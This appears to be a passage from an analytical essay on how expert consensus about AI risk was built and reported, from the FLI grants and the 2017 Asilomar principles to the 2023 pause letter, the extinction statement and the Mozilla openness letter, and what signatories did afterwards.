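Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million to pass on to researchers, according to *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a review by the charity evaluator GiveWell. In summer 2015 the Institute chose 37 research teams to share about $7 million. Its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) names Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, as the funders.

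The letter's signatories had asked for research, and the grants led to it within months, a practical result that few open letters can match. The grants also gave some signatories a financial interest in the subject. Russell, Selman and Francesca Rossi, an Italian computer scientist, had helped to plan the Puerto Rico meeting. Two years later all three spoke as grant winners at an Institute workshop (programme in Conn, 2017, *Beneficial AI 2017*). People who think a problem matters are the most likely to apply for money to work on it, so it is not surprising that some of the planners won grants. But as a result, the Institute was soon inviting people whose research it funded to say what the field should endorse.

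### How the 2017 conference chose its principles

A larger conference at Asilomar, from 5 to 8 January 2017, immediately followed the workshop. All seven members of the scientific committee had also served on the Puerto Rico committee. The sponsors included Musk, Tallinn and the investor Alexander Tamas, who all attended. Conn published a list of more than 150 participants. Forty-seven of the 79 people in the Puerto Rico photograph also attended. At least 25 participants, about one in six, had just spoken at the workshop as winners of the Institute's grants.

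The attendees still varied widely. They included LeCun, Etzioni and Andrew Ng, who then worked at the Chinese company Baidu and had been on the 2009 panel. They also included Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who founded the AI Now Institute to study the social effects of AI already in use. Most speakers agreed to let the organisers publish their slides and videos.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drafted the principles. They first read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI and compiled a long list of views on how people should manage the technology. They then looked for overlaps, simplified the wording and turned the list into draft principles. Before the conference, they surveyed attendees for improvements and additions, and revised the list heavily in response.

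At Asilomar, small groups discussed the drafts. They proposed several new principles, improved some old ones and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on how much they supported each version, and kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

The 2017 procedure was much more careful than the show of hands in 1975. Attendees could suggest changes before they arrived, support one version of a principle while rejecting another, and object without having to stand up before a room of colleagues. The organisers also announced their threshold, which few conveners do.

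The Institute published much less about the votes. Its account leaves out how many principles failed and what they were. It also omits the level of support for each principle, so one on privacy might have won 99% and one on self-improving AI 91%. A list of the failed principles would be especially useful because it would show where the attendees disagreed.

The 90% threshold also applied to each principle separately, so the vote does not show that 90% of the attendees agreed with all 23 Asilomar principles. If each principle had exactly 90% support, and a different tenth of the room rejected each of the first ten, nobody would have accepted the whole list. With the same support for each principle but unrelated opinions across them, about 9% would have accepted all 23 (0.9 to the power of 23). The real share was probably higher, since someone who likes one principle tends to like others and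 some principles may have had almost everyone's support.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher who took part, told Gizmodo that the Asilomar effort was "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity", a remark reproduced in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*. AI researchers had no common employer, licensing body or training that would have given a committee authority to speak for them.

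### What a 90% threshold can show

A threshold of 90% sounds like strong protection against a false claim of consensus. How much it protects depends on who is in the room. Suppose a field contains two groups. In group A, 95% of people back a certain principle, and in group B only 50% do. If A makes up a share *a* of the room, support in the room is

0.95*a* + 0.50(1 − *a*) = 0.50 + 0.45*a*.

For this to equal 0.90, *a* must be 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89.

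| Group A's share of the room | Support for the principle | Reaches 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | No |
| 70% | 81.5% | No |
| 80% | 86% | No |
| 89% | 90% | Yes |
| 100% | 95% | Yes |

If each group makes up half the field, 72.5% of the field supports the principle. A conference where group A fills 89% of the seats would adopt it with 90% support, and a reader who took that vote as a poll of the field would put the opposition at 10% when it was 27.5%.

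By the same arithmetic, the principle would fall well short of 90% if the attendees mirrored this field, though it would still pass under a two-thirds rule. An organiser who invites widely and keeps a 90% rule will therefore end up with principles that nearly everyone accepts, many of them rather bland. The 90% rule guards against overclaiming when attendees hold mixed views, but it can't make up for a one-sided guest list.

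A principle that 95% of each group supports would pass whatever the mix of attendees. An outsider who sees only the published list cannot tell it apart from a principle that passed because group A outnumbered group B. Publishing the results separately for each group would solve this problem. Müller and Bostrom had done this with their four groups, and the Institute could have split its survey between, say, its grant winners and everyone else.

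Some critics think the guest list was one-sided. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that the conference promoted longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a leading moral priority, and that the public had no chance to shape the agenda. They list prominent scholars of AI's present harms who were absent, including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble. Blue and Hogan wrongly state that over 1,000 people attended and that Whittaker was absent. It is also a little unfair to fault the organisers for not inviting people who did some of their best-known work after 2017.

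Their complaint about the agenda is partly right. Only five of the 23 principles are under the heading "Longer-term Issues", and just one mentions existential risk. Others cover privacy, legal transparency and a fair share of the wealth that AI creates, so the list is not mainly longtermist. Yet none of the 23 mentions biased or discriminatory systems, although journalists and researchers had already documented them by 2017. If more people who studied such systems had attended, they would probably have proposed a principle on the subject, and it is hard to imagine the other attendees rejecting it.

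Blue and Hogan also quote Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting. He wrote in 2008 that scientists from public institutions should work out rules with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Many of the leading researchers at the 2017 Asilomar meeting worked for Google, Facebook, IBM or OpenAI.

### An agreement that there was no consensus

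The nineteenth principle, on "capability caution", is the only one that mentions consensus. It reads, "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits" on what AI will be able to do. At least 90% of the participants supported the principle, including its statement that there was no consensus. Shortly before, in 2016, researchers had argued in public over what AAAI's fellows believed about superintelligence.

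The wording cautions against confident claims that AI will never reach some level, but not against confident claims that it will get there soon. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who had also signed the 2015 letter, noticed this imbalance. He told the Future of Life Institute that as a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions and "of course" agreed, but that the principle bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He worried much more about lost jobs, and about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill.

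Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, endorsed the same principle for nearly the opposite reason. He compared AI safety with cryptography, where researchers assume the worst case by default, and concluded that people should prepare for AI to become as capable as possible. Weld accepted the principle as a rule against overconfidence, while Yampolskiy took it as grounds for preparing for superintelligence, but a count of supporters includes both without showing this difference. The Institute deserves credit for publishing Weld's reservation, since readers could not have seen the disagreement from the vote alone.

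People supported other principles for a mix of reasons too. One principle was that the world should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, backed it because he expected armies to field rather stupid machines that could not tell soldiers from civilians. Stefano Ermon of Stanford backed it because he did not want his work to help start wars. Yoshua Bengio supported the principle of shared prosperity largely because he thought a more equal society would have fewer people willing to misuse AI.

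The boldest principles also use conditional wording. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) call for strict controls on systems designed for recursive self-improvement, and for efforts against catastrophic risks "commensurate with their expected impact". A researcher as sceptical as the 2009 panel could accept both, because the controls would never apply if nobody built a self-improving system, and the required effort would be close to zero if the expected impact were. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would have to support a huge programme of work under the same wording. The conditional wording probably helped these principles reach 90% support, but it also means that the vote does not show how many attendees took the dangers seriously.

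### From one list to many

After the conference the Institute opened the principles to signatures from anyone, and it has collected 5,720. According to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki, 1,797 of these, fewer than a third, come from researchers in AI and robotics, and 3,923 come from other people. Signatories could only accept or ignore the whole list, whereas the attendees had judged each principle separately.

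People who passed on the principles tended to leave out how they came about. CSER (2017), whose three founders all spoke at the conference, reported that AI leaders and scholars had agreed on them. In an undated description of its work, also titled *Asilomar AI Principles*, the Future of Life Institute calls them "widely-endorsed". Both descriptions are fair but incomplete, because neither mentions that the endorsement began with a vote of invited guests.

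In 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution endorsing the principles, which expressed its opinion but placed no duties on companies. Another California resolution, from 2023, reproduces the principles and describes them as the result of a collaboration. Its text is on LegiScan, a site that tracks American bills. Legislators who support such a text also endorse its statement that there is no consensus about the limits of AI, so it would be odd to cite the resolution as evidence that experts agree about superintelligence.

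By 2019, the Asilomar list was one of many. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) searched for documents setting out ethical principles for AI and found 84, of which 88% had appeared after 2016. Private companies had produced 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34. No African or South American country had issued its own, although some took part through international bodies.

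The three researchers read all 84 documents, labelled the ethical terms in them and grouped the labels into 11 principles. No principle appeared in every document, but five appeared in more than half.

| Principle | Documents that mention it (of 84) |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
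| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

Jobin and colleagues saw an emerging convergence around the top five principles, but found that the documents differed over what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom or what they applied to and how to put them into practice. On transparency, some documents called for companies to publish source code, and others called for them to disclose the limitations of their systems or their investments in AI. Data protection authorities and nonprofits mostly favoured audits, while companies favoured technical fixes. The two Asilomar principles on transparency are narrower than most of these proposals. One is that people should be able to find out why a system caused harm, and the other covers AI in judicial decisions.

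The documents also differed on whether responsibility lay with developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry, and on whether an AI system could itself be accountable as a person is. Those that promised to do good with AI named different beneficiaries, including a company's customers, humanity and "all sentient creatures". Some recommendations were in tension with each other. Collecting larger and more varied data can make a system less biased, for example, but is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data.

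The method makes agreement look wider than it is. "Justice and fairness" covers documents that mention equality, diversity, access to AI, or the right to challenge a decision, so two documents can both count towards the 68 without having any demands in common. Any such study has to group its labels somehow, and these researchers were open about the differences inside each group. But someone who quotes only the table will report a much stronger consensus than the study found.

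The 84 documents are also not independent of one another. The sample includes the Asilomar principles and statements from Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, all of which had staff at the 2017 conference or on its organising committee. Blue and Hogan argue that the Asilomar list set the agenda for later ones. The study doesn't trace who borrowed from whom, so it doesn't show how strong that influence was. But some of the overlap must come from people who had already worked on the same text.

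### How a community comes to share its views

Meetings are only one way experts come to agree. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI develop their ideas and pass them on. It argues that several overlapping groups have merged into a single "epistemic community", one with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. This community grew out of longtermism, the study of existential risk, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

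Ahmed and colleagues examine four activities that hold the community together. Web forums and career advisers draw in newcomers, forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, researchers write papers on making it safe, and funders offer prizes for work on questions they think important. They argue that these activities reinforce each other. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a university club, join the forums, choose a career on their advice and end up building language models at a company, while still finding safety papers to read on the same forums. Members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, so they can influence the wider debate from many places.

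In the podcast interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed said that her team began the work in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. She noticed that some computer science professors took his fund's money to free themselves from teaching and saw it as just another grant, without looking into the ideas behind it. His company collapsed that year, and Ahmed's team wondered whether the community would dissolve too, but by 2024 she thought it was bigger than ever.

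Most successful fields have forums, career advice, funders and prizes, and a person can learn a true belief from a student club, so the study doesn't show that the community is wrong about AI. But it does affect how much weight the members' agreement deserves. If 100 people make independent estimates, their errors tend to cancel out, but people who have all read the same books and forecasts are likely to make the same mistakes. When every pair of estimates has errors with correlation ρ, the average of *n* estimates is only as reliable as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of 100 estimates is only as reliable as the average of about nine independent ones.

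Nobody has measured this correlation among people who sign statements on AI, and it applies equally to critics, who also read each other's work and attend the same conferences. The correlation is still a reason to value agreement between people who came to the subject by different routes. By that standard, having both Yudkowsky and LeCun sign the Puerto Rico letter was worth more than the thousands of signatures added later, although the claims they both endorsed were very modest.

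### The principle on racing

The fifth Asilomar principle, titled "Race Avoidance," reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who all had ties to OpenAI at the time, attended the conference, and Musk signed the principles. By 2024 the four had founded or were running the competing companies OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Anthropic and xAI.

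In the interview with Hendrix, the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the AI safety movement who had spent ten years in it, described DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as part of a race to build artificial general intelligence. Torres thinks profit explains at most half of this race, and the founders' belief that superintelligence is enormously important explains much of the rest. If so, the shared concern that brought people to Puerto Rico and Asilomar also gave some of them a reason to build the technology before anyone else.

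It is harder to say whether the companies broke the principle. Despite its title, it allows competition, as long as developers cooperate to keep competition from making their systems less safe. Some companies have cooperated in this way. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, a joint body for safety research, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. But in 2017 the field had no agreed safety standards, so nobody could say what counted as cutting corners. The biologists' rules of 1975, by contrast, were specific enough for compliance to be checked.

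OpenAI's 2018 charter, another of the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues examined, makes a more definite promise about racing. If another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. However, OpenAI itself decides whether a project qualifies.

William Saunders worked for three years on OpenAI's teams for alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. After leaving, he wrote a new set of principles called *Principles for the AGI Race*. He wrote that OpenAI's mission would lead to systems smarter than their supervisors, and that nobody yet knew how to control such systems. The Future of Life Institute had reached a similar view of the industry by March 2023. Blue and Hogan recount that in its letter calling for a pause,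 the institute quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", complained that this was not happening, and warned of a "dangerous race".

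## The pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction, 2023

In the spring of 2023, two American nonprofits sought signatures from many of the same people. The Future of Life Institute published a long letter with a precise demand, and ten weeks later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that made no specific demand. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the statement.

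### A letter with a demand

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and in a way that outsiders could verify. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The signatories also wanted governments to set up regulators, make companies liable for harm and keep track of the largest pools of computing power.

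The letter gives its reasons mostly as questions about whether machines should flood the news with propaganda, whether people should automate every job, "including the fulfilling ones", and whether they should build nonhuman minds that might replace them and risk losing control of civilisation. A reader who feared only one of these outcomes, such as propaganda or the loss of control, still had a reason to sign.

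Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), they consulted Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, and the other signatories learned of the letter only when they were asked to sign. Struckman and Kupiec's *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports that the institute personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the weeks before publication. Unlike the guests at Asilomar in 2017, those asked to sign could only accept the whole text or decline.

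Someone shared the letter on social media before the embargo ended, and people added false names to the list of signatories. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* mentions fake signatures for Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the president of China. The institute then tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list.

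Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. Struckman and Kupiec put the number at over 50,000 within two months, but the institute's page now shows 31,810, probably because staff left out entries they could not verify. The institute also counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors, though neither title requires knowing much about AI.

Few people at the leading laboratories signed the pause letter, as Roose noted in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. LeCun rejected the letter's premise, and Andrew Ng called a six-month moratorium a terrible idea. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, complained that it was unclear what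 counted as "more powerful than GPT4", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

The institute answered Mitchell's point by proposing to measure a model's power by the amount of computation used to train it. It wrote that most researchers consider this a good proxy, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not name one. It told people who feared that other countries would catch up that six months was too short for that. It also admitted that its wider proposals would take longer than six months, which limited what such a short pause could achieve.

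When asked for a precedent, the institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference. But the biologists who called for that earlier pause postponed their own experiments, while most of the 2023 signatories were asking others to stop. No leading company announced a six-month pause in response to the letter.

### Why people signed the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, asked early signatories that spring why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly all the early signatories at MIT. They received 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26%, and spoke to 21 signatories. They wrote the paper for a course and admitted to "unabashed sampling bias". A signatory with second thoughts might have ignored the email or been especially keen to explain.

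Almost none of the contributors the students spoke to had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and none was confident that it would happen. Many liked the idea. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, thought it wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". But several doubted that a pause was realistic or even the right step. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, did not believe that any signatory expected one.

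Some signatories had deeper objections to the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both its request and its reasons were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

They signed anyway to draw attention to the subject. Reiner thought the letter gave companies some cover for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, wanted to reach regulators and expected little from the signatures themselves. Vardi valued the letter as the first public statement in which many technology leaders accepted that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Joe Kwon, whose research aims to make models behave predictably in new situations, would have been happy with more public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

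Their fears varied just as much, and included disinformation, better phishing emails, users who grow attached to chatbots, lost jobs and the growing power of a few companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, worried most about extinction and thought even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems. But a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe.

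Every signatory Struckman and Kupiec heard from thought that companies were developing AI too fast, and none would have left it entirely to the market. The interviews were too few to show how common each view was among the thousands of signatories, but they do show that signing the letter did not necessarily mean supporting its headline demand. For legislators who cite the letter, as Sanders does in his 2026 bill on data centres, it is better evidence that experts want regulation than that they want a pause.

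### A sentence without a demand

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher then at Cambridge, suggested a one-sentence statement. The Center for AI Safety, directed by Dan Hendrycks, organised it and released it on 30 May. Its signatories agree that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", together with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. At 22 words, the statement was short enough for Meyer (2023) to print in full in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, whereas journalists usually quote only an excerpt.

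Hendrycks told Roose that he had kept the statement short to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the specific risks or the remedies. He thought a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The March letter had included a long list of interventions.

The center first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. It then reached the major laboratories, where some employees signed. Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. Krueger similarly told a Canadian parliamentary committee that extinction was a taboo subject for most of his career, and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. If Hendrycks and Krueger are right, the field's earlier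 silence was poor evidence that researchers were unworried.

The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatories by email or through personal contact. Roose counted more than 350 at the launch, and TIME later reported more than 500. The list is much shorter than the pause letter's, and it is easier to interpret because the center gives people's jobs and sorts them into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The sorting is rough, since a director of marketing science at Meta appears as an AI scientist, while Altman is in the other group with the musician Grimes and a former president of Estonia.

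Of the three researchers who had shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, Hinton and Bengio signed, but LeCun did not. The center noted that Meta's leaders were missing, and The Decoder covered their absence under a separate heading. Meta's marketing director and one of its research scientists did sign.

At least six people who had contributed to Struckman and Kupiec's paper, including Vardi, also signed the May statement. Vardi had told the students, "Doomsday is not upon us," and had declined to predict whether it was coming. He could sign the statement without changing his mind because it gives no date.

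### What a signatory accepted

Taken literally, the one-sentence statement commits a signatory to three beliefs: that AI might cause human extinction, that people can make this less likely, and that doing so should be among the world's priorities. It gives no probability, date or remedy, and it does not specify whether an AI system would act on its own or a person would use one to kill.

A signatory could therefore think extinction very unlikely. Suppose somebody puts the chance at 0.1%. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

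8,000,000,000 × 0.001 = 8,000,000,

which is close to the number of COVID-19 deaths that governments have reported. This person can consistently rank the danger with pandemics. A person who puts the chance at 50% arrives at an expected four billion deaths and can sign the same sentence. Their estimates differ by a factor of 500, and the list of names does not show which signatory is closer to which figure.

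The statement's lack of a remedy matters as much, because people who disagree about what to do could all sign it. One signatory might want to ban the most powerful systems, another to license each of them, and a third to spend more on safety research. A fourth might think careful people should build the technology before careless ones do. The heads of the three companies could hold this last view, sign the statement and keep training larger models without contradicting themselves.

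Schneier, a well-known expert on computer security, signed the statement but later wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed any risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear weapons, as a danger "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and he conceded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". His reading illustrates a framing effect, because the familiar comparisons persuaded him to sign a sentence whose main claim he rejected. He added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

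Schneier published his second thoughts within days, but people who notice such a mistake may well keep quiet, so his case does not show how common the misreading was. Scott Niekum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, another signatory, gave a looser explanation in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023). He said AI had progressed too fast for anyone to calculate the threats, which he saw as ranging from near-term effects on minorities to long-term catastrophe.

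### Objections from researchers whom the letter cited

The first work in the pause letter's notes is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. It warned that companies were training language models on more text than anyone could check, and that these models could repeat its prejudices and produce fluent language without understanding it. The institute cited the paper, among other works, to support the claim that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks.

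The four researchers objected publicly within days. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking AI-generated material, which they had proposed themselves. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They blamed AI's harms on the people and companies that deploy automated systems. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, calls for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

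Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that citing people meant only that they supported the sentence in question. The citation still failed by that standard, because the sentence included the idea of "human-competitive intelligence", which the four rejected. The institute responded better to the charge that it ignored present harms, listing discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among its concerns and pointing to its support for the European Union's AI Act.

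Mitchell also told Reuters that the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters. PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, and Elon Musk had signed the letter. These ties are a reason to examine the institute's motives, but they do not explain why researchers with no such link signed.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut also objected when the letter cited a paper she had co-written. She told Reuters that AI did not need to reach human-level intelligence to worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. She still signed the May statement. It covers any route from AI to extinction, including one that begins with today's systems, so her objection to the letter did not apply.

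### Objections to the extinction statement

Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan did not accept the one-sentence statement either. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), they argued that the company heads who had signed it were the people best placed to reduce the danger, and that the regulations these executives proposed would entrench their power. They also argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and questioned whether extinction from AI was as pressing as nuclear war, which Russia's war in Ukraine had made an imminent threat, or the COVID-19 pandemic, which was still going on.

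They guessed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a major scientific advance. Readers could not check this against the statement because it gave no date, although a survey that October did ask AI researchers for dates and probabilities. In the center's press release, Hendrycks defended early action by noting that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. He also thought that governments and companies should deal with immediate harms at the same time. His argument shows why a distant danger can deserve attention now, but not how much it should get compared with a war.

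Some critics go further and say that talk of extinction is advertising by companies that want their products to seem powerful. Krueger told the Canadian committee that this was "demonstrably false", because researchers had voiced the concern long before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He acknowledged that executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. History supports him on the idea's origin, since AAAI's panel was already discussing the loss of human control in 2009, but that does not show why a particular executive endorsed the idea in 2023.

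LeCun and Ng doubted the danger itself. LeCun told journalists in June that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Engineers made jets very safe, but they learned a great deal from crashes. Benjamin Rosman, who signed both texts, had told Struckman and Kupiec that with AI there might be a future "where you only have one shot at getting something right". He and LeCun disagree about whether anyone would still be able to learn from the first serious failure, and a comparison with aircraft cannot settle that.

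Ng (2023), in *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, said that he respected some of the signatories but could not see how AI would cause extinction. He then talked with Hinton, and afterwards both said that AI scientists should work towards a consensus on risks, as climate scientists had done on climate change. Hinton had just signed the most widely quoted consensus claim in the field, but he still regarded consensus as something yet to be reached.

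### The Mozilla letter

On 31 October 2023, the day before governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published an open letter defending AI models that anyone can download, study and change. The *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* accepted that criminals and careless developers could misuse such models, but argued that the same was true of proprietary ones and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It called the idea that only tight corporate control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

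The letter has 1,821 signatures, including those of LeCun, Ng, Narayanan and Joy Buolamwini, who studies bias in AI systems. It is compatible with the extinction statement, since it says that openness also "needs to be a global priority" and does not deny that AI could cause extinction. Many commentators nevertheless treated the dispute over open models as one between people who feared extinction and people who did not. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, signed both texts. So did Schneier, who signed the letter five months after resolving to avoid group statements.

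Mozilla's signatories also said that they disagreed, among other things about how developers should manage and release open models. Their statement is an incompletely theorised agreement that, unusually, acknowledges the disagreement. However, it shares a weakness with the center's May list, because some signatories of each had money at stake. Mozilla's signatories included staff of Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which released or hosted open models, and the center's included executives who might have gained from rules that kept smaller rivals out.

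### How others repeated the sentence

Some politicians quoted the May statement exactly. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, quoted it in a speech the next month, but added that this was not a risk to lose sleep over and that some experts thought it would never happen. The center had not mentioned this disagreement in its own press release.

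Journalists paraphrased the statement more loosely. Roose quoted the sentence but also paraphrased it as a warning that AI "might one day" threaten humanity's existence and that society should treat it as a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. Michigan Public described it as a warning that AI "poses an existential threat to humanity", without Roose's "might". Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, described the world's biggest creators of AI as "screaming in unison". A more recent opinion column, Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, reproduced the sentence correctly but then described the executives as placing their product alongside smallpox, which the sentence does not mention.

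Krueger, who proposed the 2023 sentence, now uses stronger language. In an essay for a 2026 study of human resilience, Krueger (2026) argued that reducing the risk of extinction "ought to be an overriding priority". He was writing only for himself. The people who signed with him in 2023 agreed to "a global priority", one of several, so citing their names in support of the newer wording credits them with a claim they didn't make.

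It is hard to tell how far any of these versions changed public opinion. The center's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future, but the poll predated the statement. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published a better test in 2025. In experiments, they randomly assigned more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain to read different kinds of headlines about AI. Headlines about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This counts against the fear that talk of extinction distracts the public from these harms, at least over the short period the experiments covered.

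Hoes and Gilardi tested descriptions of the danger, and a message that experts agree about it might have a different effect. Climate campaigners can say that about 97% of climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet, but an honest message based on the May statement could give only the number of signatories. Without a defensible figure for the whole field, an experimenter could not tell which readers the message had misled.

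### What the signatories did next

Musk set up xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter asking for a pause, and launched it publicly in July. According to TIME, the center's newsletter warned that xAI would probably increase competition and leave less time for safety. Two of xAI's co-founders, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, appear on the center's list of signatories, and Hendrycks became the company's safety adviser. Musk may have believed that a pause was the best option and running his own laboratory the second best, but rivals had good reason to wonder whether he wanted a pause or just time to catch up.

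The people who signed the May statement went in many directions.

| Signatory | Role in 2023 | Later move |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, OpenAI | Co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence in 2024 |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer, OpenAI | Founded the company Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive, Inflection AI | Joined Microsoft in 2024 to lead its consumer AI work |
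| Jan Leike | Head of alignment, OpenAI | Resigned in 2024 with public criticism of OpenAI's approach to safety, then joined Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Director, Alignment Research Center | Joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Policy researcher, OpenAI | Left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts |
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, University of Montreal | Founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI designs, in 2025 |
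| Andrea Miotti | Head of strategy, Conjecture | Founded the campaign group ControlAI |

All eight could say they were treating the risk of extinction as a priority. Three of them did so by building more AI, either at new companies or at a larger one, while Miotti campaigned for governments to prohibit superintelligence.

Signatories took opposing sides in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The center's political arm was one of the bill's sponsors. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Musk supported it, while OpenAI and Google opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made some of them, it concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. About fifteen months after agreeing on the May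 2023 statement, signatories were thus divided over a specific law, and over the kind of detail that Hendrycks had kept out of the statement. Opponents of the bill could still agree with everything in the statement, since many of them said they preferred federal rules.

Altman's own position moved further. In May 2023 he told the US Senate that the risks of advanced AI warranted government intervention, and he supported government licences for the makers of the most powerful models. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him what would happen if the United States required government approval before companies released AI systems, and Altman said it would be disastrous. Licensing a developer is different from approving each release, but the two policies are similar enough that this was a real change of direction.

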